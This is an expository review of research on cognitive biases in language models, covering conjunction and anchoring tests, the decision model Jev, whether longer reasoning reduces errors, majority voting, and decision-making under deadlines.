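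The decline was uneven. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested older models on a stock-ordering problem that psychologists have long given to people. Suppose a newspaper costs a seller $1 and sells for $4, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 copies. Another copy is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above one in four, so the best order is 75. People tend to order too close to the average demand of 50, so they order too few copies in this case and too many when profit margins are low. GPT-4 made the same errors, and its orders were up to 70 percent further from the best order than people's were, while GPT-4o came close to the best order.

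By 2026 leading models passed most of the classic tests. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, repeated several of them on current commercial models and did not find the errors earlier researchers had reported. In a study by Imannezhad and colleagues, cited in Jhang's (2026) *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, GPT-5 violated the conjunction rule in 18.8 percent of its judgments, compared with 58.5 percent for people.

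A model might pass a classic test because it can solve the problem or because its training data included the answer. Avena and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by disguising famous probability puzzles while keeping their structure. They tested eight models, each with and without instructions to reason step by step. Almost all the answers to the famous versions were right, but accuracy was more than 20 percent lower on the disguised ones. The true gap may be larger, because some of the stronger models identified the original puzzle despite the disguise.

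They also altered the Monty Hall problem so that its famous answer became wrong. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times in three.

In the new version there are two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one special sheep, which the host cannot tell from the ordinary one. The host opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep. If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the chance of this was one half, and if it hides the ordinary sheep, the chance was zero. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the contestant already has the special sheep, so the contestant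 should stay, but several models gave switching as the answer.

Avena and colleagues also report average accuracy of 96 percent on 50 textbook exercises and 59 percent on 20 counterintuitive problems. This gap is harder to interpret because the two sets contain different problems, and one may simply be more difficult. The best score on the counterintuitive set was 84 percent, by ChatGPT 5.4 in its thinking mode, but OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

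### Jev, a model built for quick decisions

The models in these tests were built for general use, but Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is designed specifically for fast decisions. It takes a description of a situation and a set of possible answers, and returns a choice or a score with probabilities that other software can act on. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, borrowing Kahneman's term.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 responses from Jev in late September and early October 2026. For most of the tests of reasoning and judgment, they used both a well-known problem and an adapted version. Where Jev had to choose between options, they also reversed the order of the options.

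Jev gave the right answer in all 4,500 attempts at nine cognitive reflection problems, three of them adapted. Each of these problems has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence, but many people say 10.

In the conjunction test, Jev had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. It was right in all 500 attempts at the original problem and wrong in all 500 attempts at an adapted one. Reversing the order of the options changed the probabilities slightly but never the answer.

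Its average confidence in the wrong answers was about 95 percent. When there are two options, Jev's confidence is calculated as

confidence = 2 × (probability of the preferred option) − 1

Jev gave the wrong option a probability of about 97 or 98 percent, which produces a confidence of about 95 percent. Because the confidence score only restates the probability, users can't use it to tell when the probability is wrong. TypeSafe trains Jev's probabilities to match how often its answers are right, but probabilities can be accurate across a broad collection of questions and still be far off for one kind of question.

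To find out whether the adapted problem was unusual, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more conjunction problems, which varied in subject, wording, language and how plausible the added detail was. Jev gave the wrong answer in 54 percent of 15,000 attempts. Its answers were far from random, although coin flips would produce a similar error rate. Jev was always wrong on nine problems and always right on eleven. On two others, it was always right with the options in one order and always wrong with them in the other.

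Asking Jev the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer would therefore rarely help. The 54 percent figure is also imprecise, because the 15,000 attempts covered only 30 problems. Even if those were a random sample of all such problems, the overall error rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 70 percent.

Some of these items may have more than one reading, as Gigerenzer argued about the Linda problem. But under any one reading, the order of the options does not change the right answer. Some of the answers that changed with the order must therefore be wrong, unless the order also changed how Jev interpreted the question.

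### What a perfect score on a familiar test can hide

Detecting a systematic error requires testing different problems. Suppose a tester had tried only the original conjunction problem and seen 500 correct answers out of 500. If these had been answers to 500 problems drawn at random, the tester could be about 95 percent sure that Jev's error rate was below 0.6 percent, but 500 attempts at one problem don't support that conclusion. On the adapted problem, Jev's error rate was 100 percent.

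The gap could mean that Jev had learned the answer to the famous problem from its training data. Imperatrice and colleagues say their results do not prove this, and the adapted problem might be harder for some other reason. But Mukherjee and Chang's older model showed a similar gap between the Linda problem and new cases, and Avena and colleagues found the same kind with different puzzles. The most robust finding about language models here is therefore that success on a famous problem is poor evidence that a model will solve a new one with the same logic.

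Jev scored perfectly on the adapted reflection problems, so adapting a problem does not always reveal a weakness. A good test would include many new problems of each kind, present the options in every order and report results for each problem. An overall average would combine the eleven conjunction problems that Jev always solved with the nine it never solved, which would hide how predictable its errors are.

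### Small biases and hidden shifts

On the other tests, Jev usually showed much less bias than people do. The framing test offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result, with both described as either gains or losses. People tend to prefer the certain outcome when they read about gains and the gamble when they read about losses. In the anchoring test, Jev was first given the total of two dice, which was irrelevant, then read about a shoplifting case and rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from three to nine months. The table compares Jev's results with people's in the original studies.

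| Test | People | Jev, original problem | Jev, adapted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction: share of answers that were wrong | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| Framing: share choosing certainty, gains then losses | 72%, then 22% | 100%, then 97% | 100%, then 100% |
| Anchoring: longer sentence after a dice total of 9 than after 3 | 2.5 months | not tested | 0.3 months |

The dice affected the sentences given by the legal professionals in the anchoring study about eight times as much as they affected Jev's. The comparison is rough, because Jev's scale limited how far its answers could move, and TypeSafe warns against reading exact values into scores that fall between two levels. Jev's average sentence fell slightly between totals of 2 and 4, then generally rose, and was nearly half a month longer at the highest total than at the lowest. This difference remained after averaging 500 responses to each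 total, so the effect is systematic, although small.

Jev's probabilities can change a great deal while its choices stay the same. In the original framing problem, describing outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points, even though it almost always chose the certain option. In the adapted problem, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points. Framing therefore affects Jev's probabilities, but these results do not show that it consistently favors gambles when outcomes are described as losses.

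The sunk-cost test gave a more consistent result. The sunk-cost error is continuing with a bad project because of money already spent on it. Jev rejected further investment in all 2,000 responses, but earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1 percent to 6 or 7 percent in the original problem, and from 0 to about 9 percent in the adapted one. The probability rose whichever option came first.

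Such shifts matter when software acts on the probability as well as the choice. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if Jev assigns that option a probability of at least 80 percent, and otherwise passes the request to a person. A shift from 83 to 77 percent sends the request to a person, even though automatic handling is still the option to which Jev assigns the highest probability.

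In the largest part of the study, which had 25,000 responses, Jev was asked to recommend an opening price for a car. The buyers differed only in their names and, in half the responses, in explicit labels for ethnicity and gender. Average prices were roughly $29,500 and differed by at most about $20 among the six demographic groups. This is encouraging for car pricing, but it does not show that Jev treats people equally in other scenarios.

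### Models and experts assess the same patients

Unlike these tests, professional decisions often have neither a clear right answer nor a clear reason why some detail should not matter. In Poland, boards of specialists decide whether people with disabilities qualify for support, sometimes in less than ten minutes. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The participants rated each person's level of functioning and then decided whether that person needed constant or long-term help.

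Wodziński and colleagues tested for anchoring by moving descriptions of a person's difficulties to the beginning of the case. They tested for representativeness by attaching a photograph in which the person looked either distressed or neutral to happy. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on the experts or the models. They caution that the samples were small and the changes may have been too subtle, so this does not show that either group is immune to these biases.

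Another problem in both groups was that decisions about support had no significant relationship to ratings of functioning, although one would expect people with lower ratings to receive support more often. The small samples limit this finding too, since a real relationship might not have reached significance.

Physicians and psychologists also seemed to apply different standards. They rated functioning similarly, but physicians granted support in an average of 3.7 cases and psychologists in 5.4. Most psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs among a person's "basic life needs", while most physicians and most models applied the term mainly to physical functions and self-care, such as eating and dressing. The models granted support in an average of 3.6 cases, which Wodziński and colleagues take as evidence that they decide like physicians.

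That comparison is uncertain because the averages may not cover the same number of assessments. Each expert assessed ten cases, while each model assessed both versions of every case, twenty in all. If the models' average is out of twenty, they granted support only about half as often as the physicians. Either way, the models' definitions of basic needs are evidence of a shared leaning. One model after another could refuse support to a person whose main difficulty is communication, and asking several models would not provide a truly independent opinion.

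### When wording, order and format change the result

Many of the other findings depend on details of the test, such as the order of the options. In an adapted problem about public safety, Jev chose between two equally expensive programmes, one that eliminated a small risk completely and another that prevented more harm overall. It chose the programme that prevented more harm 99.6 percent of the time when that programme was listed second, but only 65.6 percent of the time when it was listed first. Yet Tobias Deußer and colleagues found in 2026 that changing the order of the options did not affect Jev's accuracy on a set of exam questions. Order may matter most when Jev has little reason to prefer either option, since its average confidence in the safety problem was only 11 to 34 percent. This cannot be the whole explanation, because changing the order reversed every answer on two conjunction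 problems.

Earlier messages can also change how much bias a model shows on a question. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured nine biases in eight models, most of them from 2024, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 a strong one. Adding a neutral user message before the question raised the average score in seven models, for example from 0.35 to 0.44 in a small version of Llama 3.1, but lowered it from 0.39 to 0.29 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tests that use isolated questions may therefore misestimate a model's bias in conversation.

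A misleading message can do more damage. Average accuracy fell by 34 percent when Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer and another model's mistaken reasoning to their counterintuitive problems. It fell by about 10 percent when they added a wrong answer alone or with an argument they had written themselves.

The requested answer format also affects accuracy. Jhang asked models for several probability estimates, either alone or with a weight for each one. Asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems with a known Bayesian answer. Using the weights to combine the estimates made almost no difference, so the increase came from the request for weights.

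This sensitivity may explain why researchers disagree about anchoring. Jhang notes that Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations, while Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they told the models to ignore the anchor. Neither result supports a single figure for how susceptible language models are to anchoring.

An effect that varies from one experiment to another can still cause systematic errors in use, because software usually sends its questions in a fixed format. In the safety problem, Jev would choose wrongly about once in 250 decisions if a program always listed the better option second, but about once in three if it always listed that option first.

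## Whether longer reasoning corrects the errors

A natural reply to the second premise is that a system can reconsider its first answer. Many of these errors came from quick answers, and theories of fast and slow thinking predict that slow thought can override the biases of fast thought. If a language model's written reasoning works like slow thought, its biases should shrink as the reasoning gets longer. The step-by-step account of anchoring also predicts this, because in that account each further step moves the estimate closer to the truth.

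### Measuring bias against the amount of reasoning

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this prediction on seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The test used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, availability, loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains), escalation of commitment (the sunk-cost error) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with a change that should not affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered each version ten times per setting by choosing a point on a scale. The whole study used 12,350 model calls.

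The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. If the average moves from 4 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 11, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. A positive score means the average moved in the direction psychologists have found in people.

Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.) The amount of reasoning did not closely follow these limits. At the three limits above zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620 tokens, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 at each. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged roughly 1,300 to 1,600 and often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. Kraishan therefore measured the amount of reasoning by the number of tokens each model actually produced.

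The biases did not reliably shrink in any model as reasoning increased. Reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on average than their counterparts without reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157; 95 percent confidence interval, −0.010 to 0.074). The typical shift was about a quarter of the scale, so the interval allows for only a small improvement on these scenarios.

Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in humans. All seven models' estimates moved towards the irrelevant number, by an average of 0.16. Framing reliably moved answers the opposite way from humans, which is still an error if the wording should not matter. The average score for loss aversion was strongly negative, but Kraishan suggests that a decision-maker who maximised expected value would produce the same shift. If so, the two versions called for different answers, and the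 shift is not an error.

Telling the models to restate every number before answering seemed to reduce anchoring, although more reasoning had not. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested it, but the reduction was only 0.015, or about a tenth of the anchor's average pull, and it narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance (p = .057).

The study used only five scenarios per bias, and the reasoning was short, with no model averaging more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. The models are also well behind the best current ones, and Haiku was a small model even in 2025. The study is good evidence that a modest amount of extra reasoning does little to reduce these biases, but it can't show what a stronger model would do with much more.

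Two other studies also found that errors changed little with more reasoning effort. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports nearly identical confirmation-bias effects at medium and high effort. Jhang asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model, for the probability of a statement and of the same statement with a detail added. The model rated the longer statement higher relative to the shorter one when the questions came in separate calls than when they came together. The difference was 3.37 percentage points at low effort and 3.34 at high effort.

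### Studies that found less anchoring

Other researchers have found less anchoring in reasoning models. For *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), Huang, Bie and colleagues gave 11 models 100 questions. In one example, the models were asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. Anchors clearly affected the answers to 22 and 25 percent of the questions in the two reasoning models, and to 27 to 61 percent in the other nine.

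This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because most of the other nine models were much smaller. GPT-4o, one of the few large ones, was only about two points worse than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When Huang and colleagues told two small models to think carefully before answering, the share of anchored questions rose slightly.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared QwQ, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5, the model it was developed from. They had models haggle over second-hand goods and housing, and told the seller to open with a high price. They measured the buyer's result on a scale where 1 is the buyer's target price and 0 is the highest price the buyer would accept. The high opening lowered Qwen2.5's result by 0.41 and QwQ's by 0.26. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o only when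 the prompt revealed the seller's tactic. In that case, o1's result fell by 0.20 and GPT-4o's by 0.32. In one such negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,850, and GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and o1 at $1,950.

A buyer can reason about why a seller chose an opening price and how to respond to it, but a random number offers nothing comparable to reason about. A model might therefore become better at bargaining without becoming less susceptible to irrelevant anchors.

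A model's stored knowledge also affects how strongly an anchor moves its estimates. In Jhang's tests, changing a random number shifted the estimates of Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, by about 95 percent of the change. The number had little effect on GPT-6.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. But preliminary screening showed that GPT-6.1 could already answer many of the questions correctly, and anchors have little effect on such questions. A large knowledge store may therefore protect a model from anchoring on factual questions but not on forecasts or judgments that nobody can look up.

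### Problems with checkable answers

Reasoning helps much more when a problem has an answer that the model can check. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, each with thinking turned on and off, so each comparison used the same network. The models answered each of 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and other subjects eight times. Turning thinking on reduced the share of problems that a model got wrong on most attempts from 37 percent to 14 percent.

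Longer reasoning can even undo the effect of a planted wrong answer, which is close to an anchor. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) interrupted a small DeepSeek model at 90 points where it already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. They inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that it had made a mistake and giving a wrong answer as the correct one. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right 32 percent of the time and usually repeated the planted answer. Letting it continue reasoning raised this to 94 percent, almost the same as without the false correction.

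A likely explanation is that the model can redo a calculation and find that the planted answer conflicts with the result. An open-ended estimate has no such result to check an anchor against, and a model that reasons for longer may keep returning to the anchor. The reply to the second premise is therefore strong for decisions like the one in the fibre laboratory, where the evidence and payoffs determine the answer, but much weaker for decisions like the Polish disability assessments, where even the experts applied different standards.

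### Consistent and scattered failures

A model that gets a question wrong may or may not give the same wrong answer on the next attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running the same model on the same question at least 30 times in most of their tests. They split the error into squared bias and variance as before, assuming no noise, and define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

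error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For a set of questions, the measure is the total variance divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means all of the error comes from variance.

Suppose two models answer a question with four options, and each is right 40 percent of the time. When the first is wrong, it always chooses the same option, while the second chooses each of the three wrong options equally often. If each answer is written as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, its squared error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so both models have an average error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

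| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 40%, one wrong option 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Right 40%, three wrong options 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of this split, but the squared version gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about topics such as being switched off. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer.

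Harder questions also take more reasoning, so this pattern alone does not show that length matters. The researchers therefore split the runs on each science question into a shorter and a longer half, and split the runs on each software repair the same way by number of actions. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered.

Even so, the extra length may not cause the inconsistency, because a model that is stuck or uncertain might both write more and answer less consistently. Requesting more reasoning is a better test of cause and effect. Doing so improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

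These findings limit the second premise, because some of the errors that remain after long reasoning are not consistently in one direction. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that bias could become the main source of error if developers train a system towards the wrong objective. They could not test this because their tasks had clear right answers.

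### How the findings fit together

The results on incoherence and on anchoring measure different things, so they need not conflict. Kraishan averaged ten answers before calculating each shift, which removes much of the scatter and leaves mainly the systematic part. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while the systematic part stays the same.

For example, suppose an anchor moves a model's average answer by 1.6 points on an 11-point scale, so the squared bias is 2.56. If the variance is 1, error-incoherence is 28 percent. If longer reasoning raises the variance to 4, error-incoherence rises to 61 percent, but the anchor still moves the average answer by 1.6 points.

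Althoubi's results seem to conflict more directly with those of Hägele and colleagues, because turning thinking on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one set of general questions, the probability of a match rose from 59 to 77 percent in the larger model. The pattern remained when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

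But Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. Both findings can be true if turning reasoning on removes many scattered errors but leaves some repeated ones, and unusually long runs are those where the reasoning has gone wrong. Althoubi also cites Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues, who found that forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point makes its answers vary more and lowers its accuracy.

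### When voting helps

Repeated sampling can correct scattered errors but not consistent ones. The usual method, called self-consistency, is to run a model several times and take the most common answer. A single answer from either model in the table is right 40 percent of the time. If each model answers 101 times, the most common answer is right about 2 percent of the time for the first model and about 99 percent of the time for the second.

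Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32 and confirmed that doubling the group size halved the variance and left the bias unchanged.

Voting among repeated answers works well when errors are mostly scattered across different wrong answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an early experiment in which voting raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Results were worse on harder questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected about 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small models without reasoning modes. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of the questions for one model and 66 percent for the other.

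Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 percent in one model and from 27 to 31 percent in the other. If a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time but gives one wrong answer more often, voting can reduce its accuracy on that question to almost zero. On the smaller number of questions where the right answer is already the most common, voting can raise accuracy by much more than 30 points. The average alone does not show on how many questions accuracy fell.

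Agreement between the answers was not a reliable sign that they were right. The majority answer from Bahuguna's better model was right on only 52.5 percent of the questions where its answers agreed most. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that a strong but wrong consensus can form only when one wrong answer attracts most of the votes. Its measurements suggest this is common. Where a wrong answer led, it typically received two thirds to three quarters of the wrong votes.

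Adding more voters doesn't solve the problem if they tend to err together. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of *n* is worth when the correlation between them is *γ*:

effective number of voters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Using different models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

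Althoubi found that, on one set of mathematics problems, a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors whether thinking was on or off. Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, which could make voting less effective, but it also left fewer problems for a vote to get wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can also make a right answer wrong. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports that accuracy in six models was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points lower at the end of reasoning than at its peak. Part of this gap may be due to chance, because the peak is chosen after seeing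 the results.

Some accuracy curves fall because the model finishes the easier problems first, and only unfinished problems are counted. Suppose a model is working on four problems and has the right answer to three of them, so its accuracy is 75 percent. Once it finishes two of those three, its accuracy on the remaining two problems is 50 percent, even though none of its answers has changed. Zhou and colleagues found this effect in several small models on mathematics problems. In one, accuracy on unfinished problems fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Better answers to the problems still in progress raised the figure by 8.5 points, but the removal of the easier problems lowered it by 16.8.

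Another test measured real losses by restarting the model from 379 points where it had the right answer. The model went on to lose that answer 3.6 percent of the time on average, mostly on a few problems. Even a rule that used the right answers to decide when to stop would have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing longer and shorter reasoning on the same questions. One task was to count the fruits of a person who had an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probability added to the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned longer. It tried to use all the information in the question, including the irrelevant parts.

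The decline depended on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable when asked for more reasoning on the fruit questions, and it improved when the distraction was computer code. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent as its reasoning got longer, but only when Gema and colleagues let the model set the length itself. As in the study of incoherence, those long runs may have been a sign of confusion rather than its cause. On ordinary arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer.

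In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 followed a good rule of thumb and relied mainly on study hours. With more reasoning, it gave increasing weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well, and its errors grew. Showing it 8 or 16 other students with their real grades largely corrected the problem, even when it reasoned at length.

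## Deciding before the deadline

Reasoning corrects many errors when a problem has a checkable answer, but it can take seconds or minutes, and a decision may be due sooner. Barazandeh and colleagues measured how much of the benefit remains under a deadline. Their simulated laboratory draws optical fibre and makes quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor particles. A program can calculate the best decision in both tasks, so they could measure each answer's regret, which is the expected score of the best action minus that of the chosen action.

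Regret weights mistakes by how much they matter. If a sample is good with probability 0.55, accepting it is worth 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1, so wrongly rejecting it has a regret of 0.1. Wrongly rejecting the fibre sample that was almost certainly good has a regret of nearly 1.

When lateness did not count, thinking reduced the average regret of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 from 0.268 to 0.057 over 1,200 decisions. Much of the gain came from recognising that no time remained to keep working on the sample, which the model had to infer from the schedule. Asking for medium or high effort brought no detectable further gain.

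A second study allowed only acceptance or rejection, with rejection as the fallback. Thinking mode earned 0.123 more per decision than fast mode with a 60-second limit, but only 0.005 more with a 2.1-second limit, because just 54.5 percent of its answers arrived in time, compared with 98.8 percent of fast mode's. That limit excluded any delay before the request was sent. In a version where the clock started when the measurement became available, preparing and spacing out the requests made almost every answer late at 2.1 seconds in both modes.

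To find out which answers were lost to the deadline, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one fast and one thinking answer to each of 1,200 new decisions, then checked which would have arrived within 2.1 seconds. The late thinking answers gained an average of 0.251 over rejecting, about five times the 0.051 gained by the on-time thinking answers, 96 percent of which contained no reasoning. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning gained 0.526, but none met the deadline. The cases that prompted long reasoning may also have been the ones with most to gain, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

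### Why two good averages give a wrong prediction

Someone choosing a model might multiply the average value of its answers by the share that arrive on time. Suppose the answers are worth 0.2 more than the fallback on average, and half arrive on time. The predicted gain is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per decision. But if the on-time answers are worth only 0.05 more than the fallback and the late ones 0.35 more, the average is still 0.2, but the real gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per decision, a quarter of the prediction.

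To get the general formula, let *t* be the share of answers that arrive on time, and let *a* and *b* be the average gains of on-time and late answers. The average over all answers is *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*, so the prediction is *t* times that. The system delivers only *ta*. Subtracting gives

overestimate = *t*(1 − *t*)(*b* − *a*)

With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.075, which is how much the prediction of 0.1 was too high. The prediction is correct if every answer is on time, if every answer is late, or if late and on-time answers are worth the same on average. If late answers are worth less, the prediction is too low. Measuring the two averages more precisely does not correct this error, because neither average shows whether the slow answers are the valuable ones.

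In the study of 1,200 recorded answers, Barazandeh and colleagues made this calculation within groups of similar decisions. Based on the averages, thinking was expected to deliver 0.047 per decision at 2.1 seconds, about the same as fast mode, but it delivered 0.023, less than half as much as fast mode. When they repeated the study on 300 new decisions, the averages again overstated thinking's advantage, but thinking did slightly better than fast mode, by a margin that could be due to chance. The evidence that the averages overestimate thinking is therefore stronger than the evidence that fast mode does better.

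The fallback for late answers also matters. When the researchers rescored the same answers, treating each late one as a decision to accept the sample, the averages understated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

### Faster models, harder cases and busy servers

A better model may not need the extra time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an average regret of 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, a difference that could be due to chance. Its fast mode was nearly as good as Haiku's thinking mode, although the two models were tested on different sets of decisions. A longer deadline did not detectably increase the advantage of thinking for Sonnet.

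Specialised fast models have improved too. In *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest models that answer in a single pass matched or beat quick general-purpose models on isolated decisions, in a quarter of the time. Small single-pass models rarely succeeded at tasks that required a series of decisions. In *SO-Arena* (2026), the best openly available fast models answered tens of times faster than GPT-6 Luna, which reasons before answering, but scored about ten points lower.

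Good average performance can also hide weakness on hard cases. Barazandeh and colleagues defined a hard decision as one where two simple rules both fail. One rule is to accept if the latest quality reading is at least 0.8, and the other is to accept if the average reading is at least 0.8. Without thinking, Haiku and Sonnet chose the best action on only 17 to 28 percent of hard decisions. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so the fast answers tended to agree with the simple rules. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking was right 88 percent of the time, but its median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones. Within 2.1 seconds, no model delivered more than 0.044 per hard decision, compared with 0.422 for the exact calculation. Only 2.5 percent of ordinary cases in the simulation are hard, so they barely affect Sonnet's average.

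Response times measured on a lightly loaded server may not hold when it is busy. On a single graphics processor running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 tripled the server's total output. But each answer took longer, and the share of thinking-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2 to 1.4 percent.

One precaution is to request a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time, then use the thinking answer if it arrives before the deadline and the fast one otherwise. On recorded answers, this beat the better single mode by a small margin, 0.0077 per decision, and cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive.

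### Games that do not pause

The laboratory sample doesn't change while the model thinks, but in a changing environment the model can reach an answer that was right only for an earlier situation. To study this, Wen, Ye and colleagues built Real-Time Reasoning Gym, described in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025). It has three games: crossing a road through traffic, steering a growing snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. Each game advances after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has chosen a move. If it hasn't, the player keeps going in the same direction or stands idle.

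One study used games to compare two kinds of agent built on DeepSeek models. A reactive agent chooses one move per step with limited computation, while a planning agent reasons for as long as it needs before producing a sequence of moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 on easy versions of the games to 0.15 on hard ones. The planning agent scored 0.92 when each step allowed 32,000 tokens but only 0.05 when it allowed 4,000.

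The snake game shows both failures. The reactive agent went for the nearest food, trapped itself, and hit something three moves later. The planning agent recognised the trap, but the snake had moved by then, and the plan for its old position steered it into a wall.

Their remedy, AgileThinker, runs two models in parallel. One reasons without interruption, and the other chooses each move after reading the latest position and the first model's unfinished reasoning. Its score fell only to 0.50 on hard games and to 0.58 under the tightest limit. Cutting off the reasoning model when its tokens ran out worked much worse than the reactive agent, because the truncated reasoning usually contained no move.

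AgileThinker also did best on a real clock:

| Game | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing traffic | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Each step in that test lasted six minutes, however, so it says little about decisions that must be made in a second.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested models on a much shorter timescale. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, which took about half a second, played six types of video game scored from 0 to 100. When the games paused during each response, GPT-6.1-sol averaged about 44 and Jev about 28. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 and Jev 13.5. No model they tested averaged more than 16.6 in the running games, so speed alone was not enough to score well.

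### Knowing when to think

A system could save time by reasoning only when the value of computation is positive. It would have to estimate that value quickly, and the obvious signal is low confidence in the fast answer.

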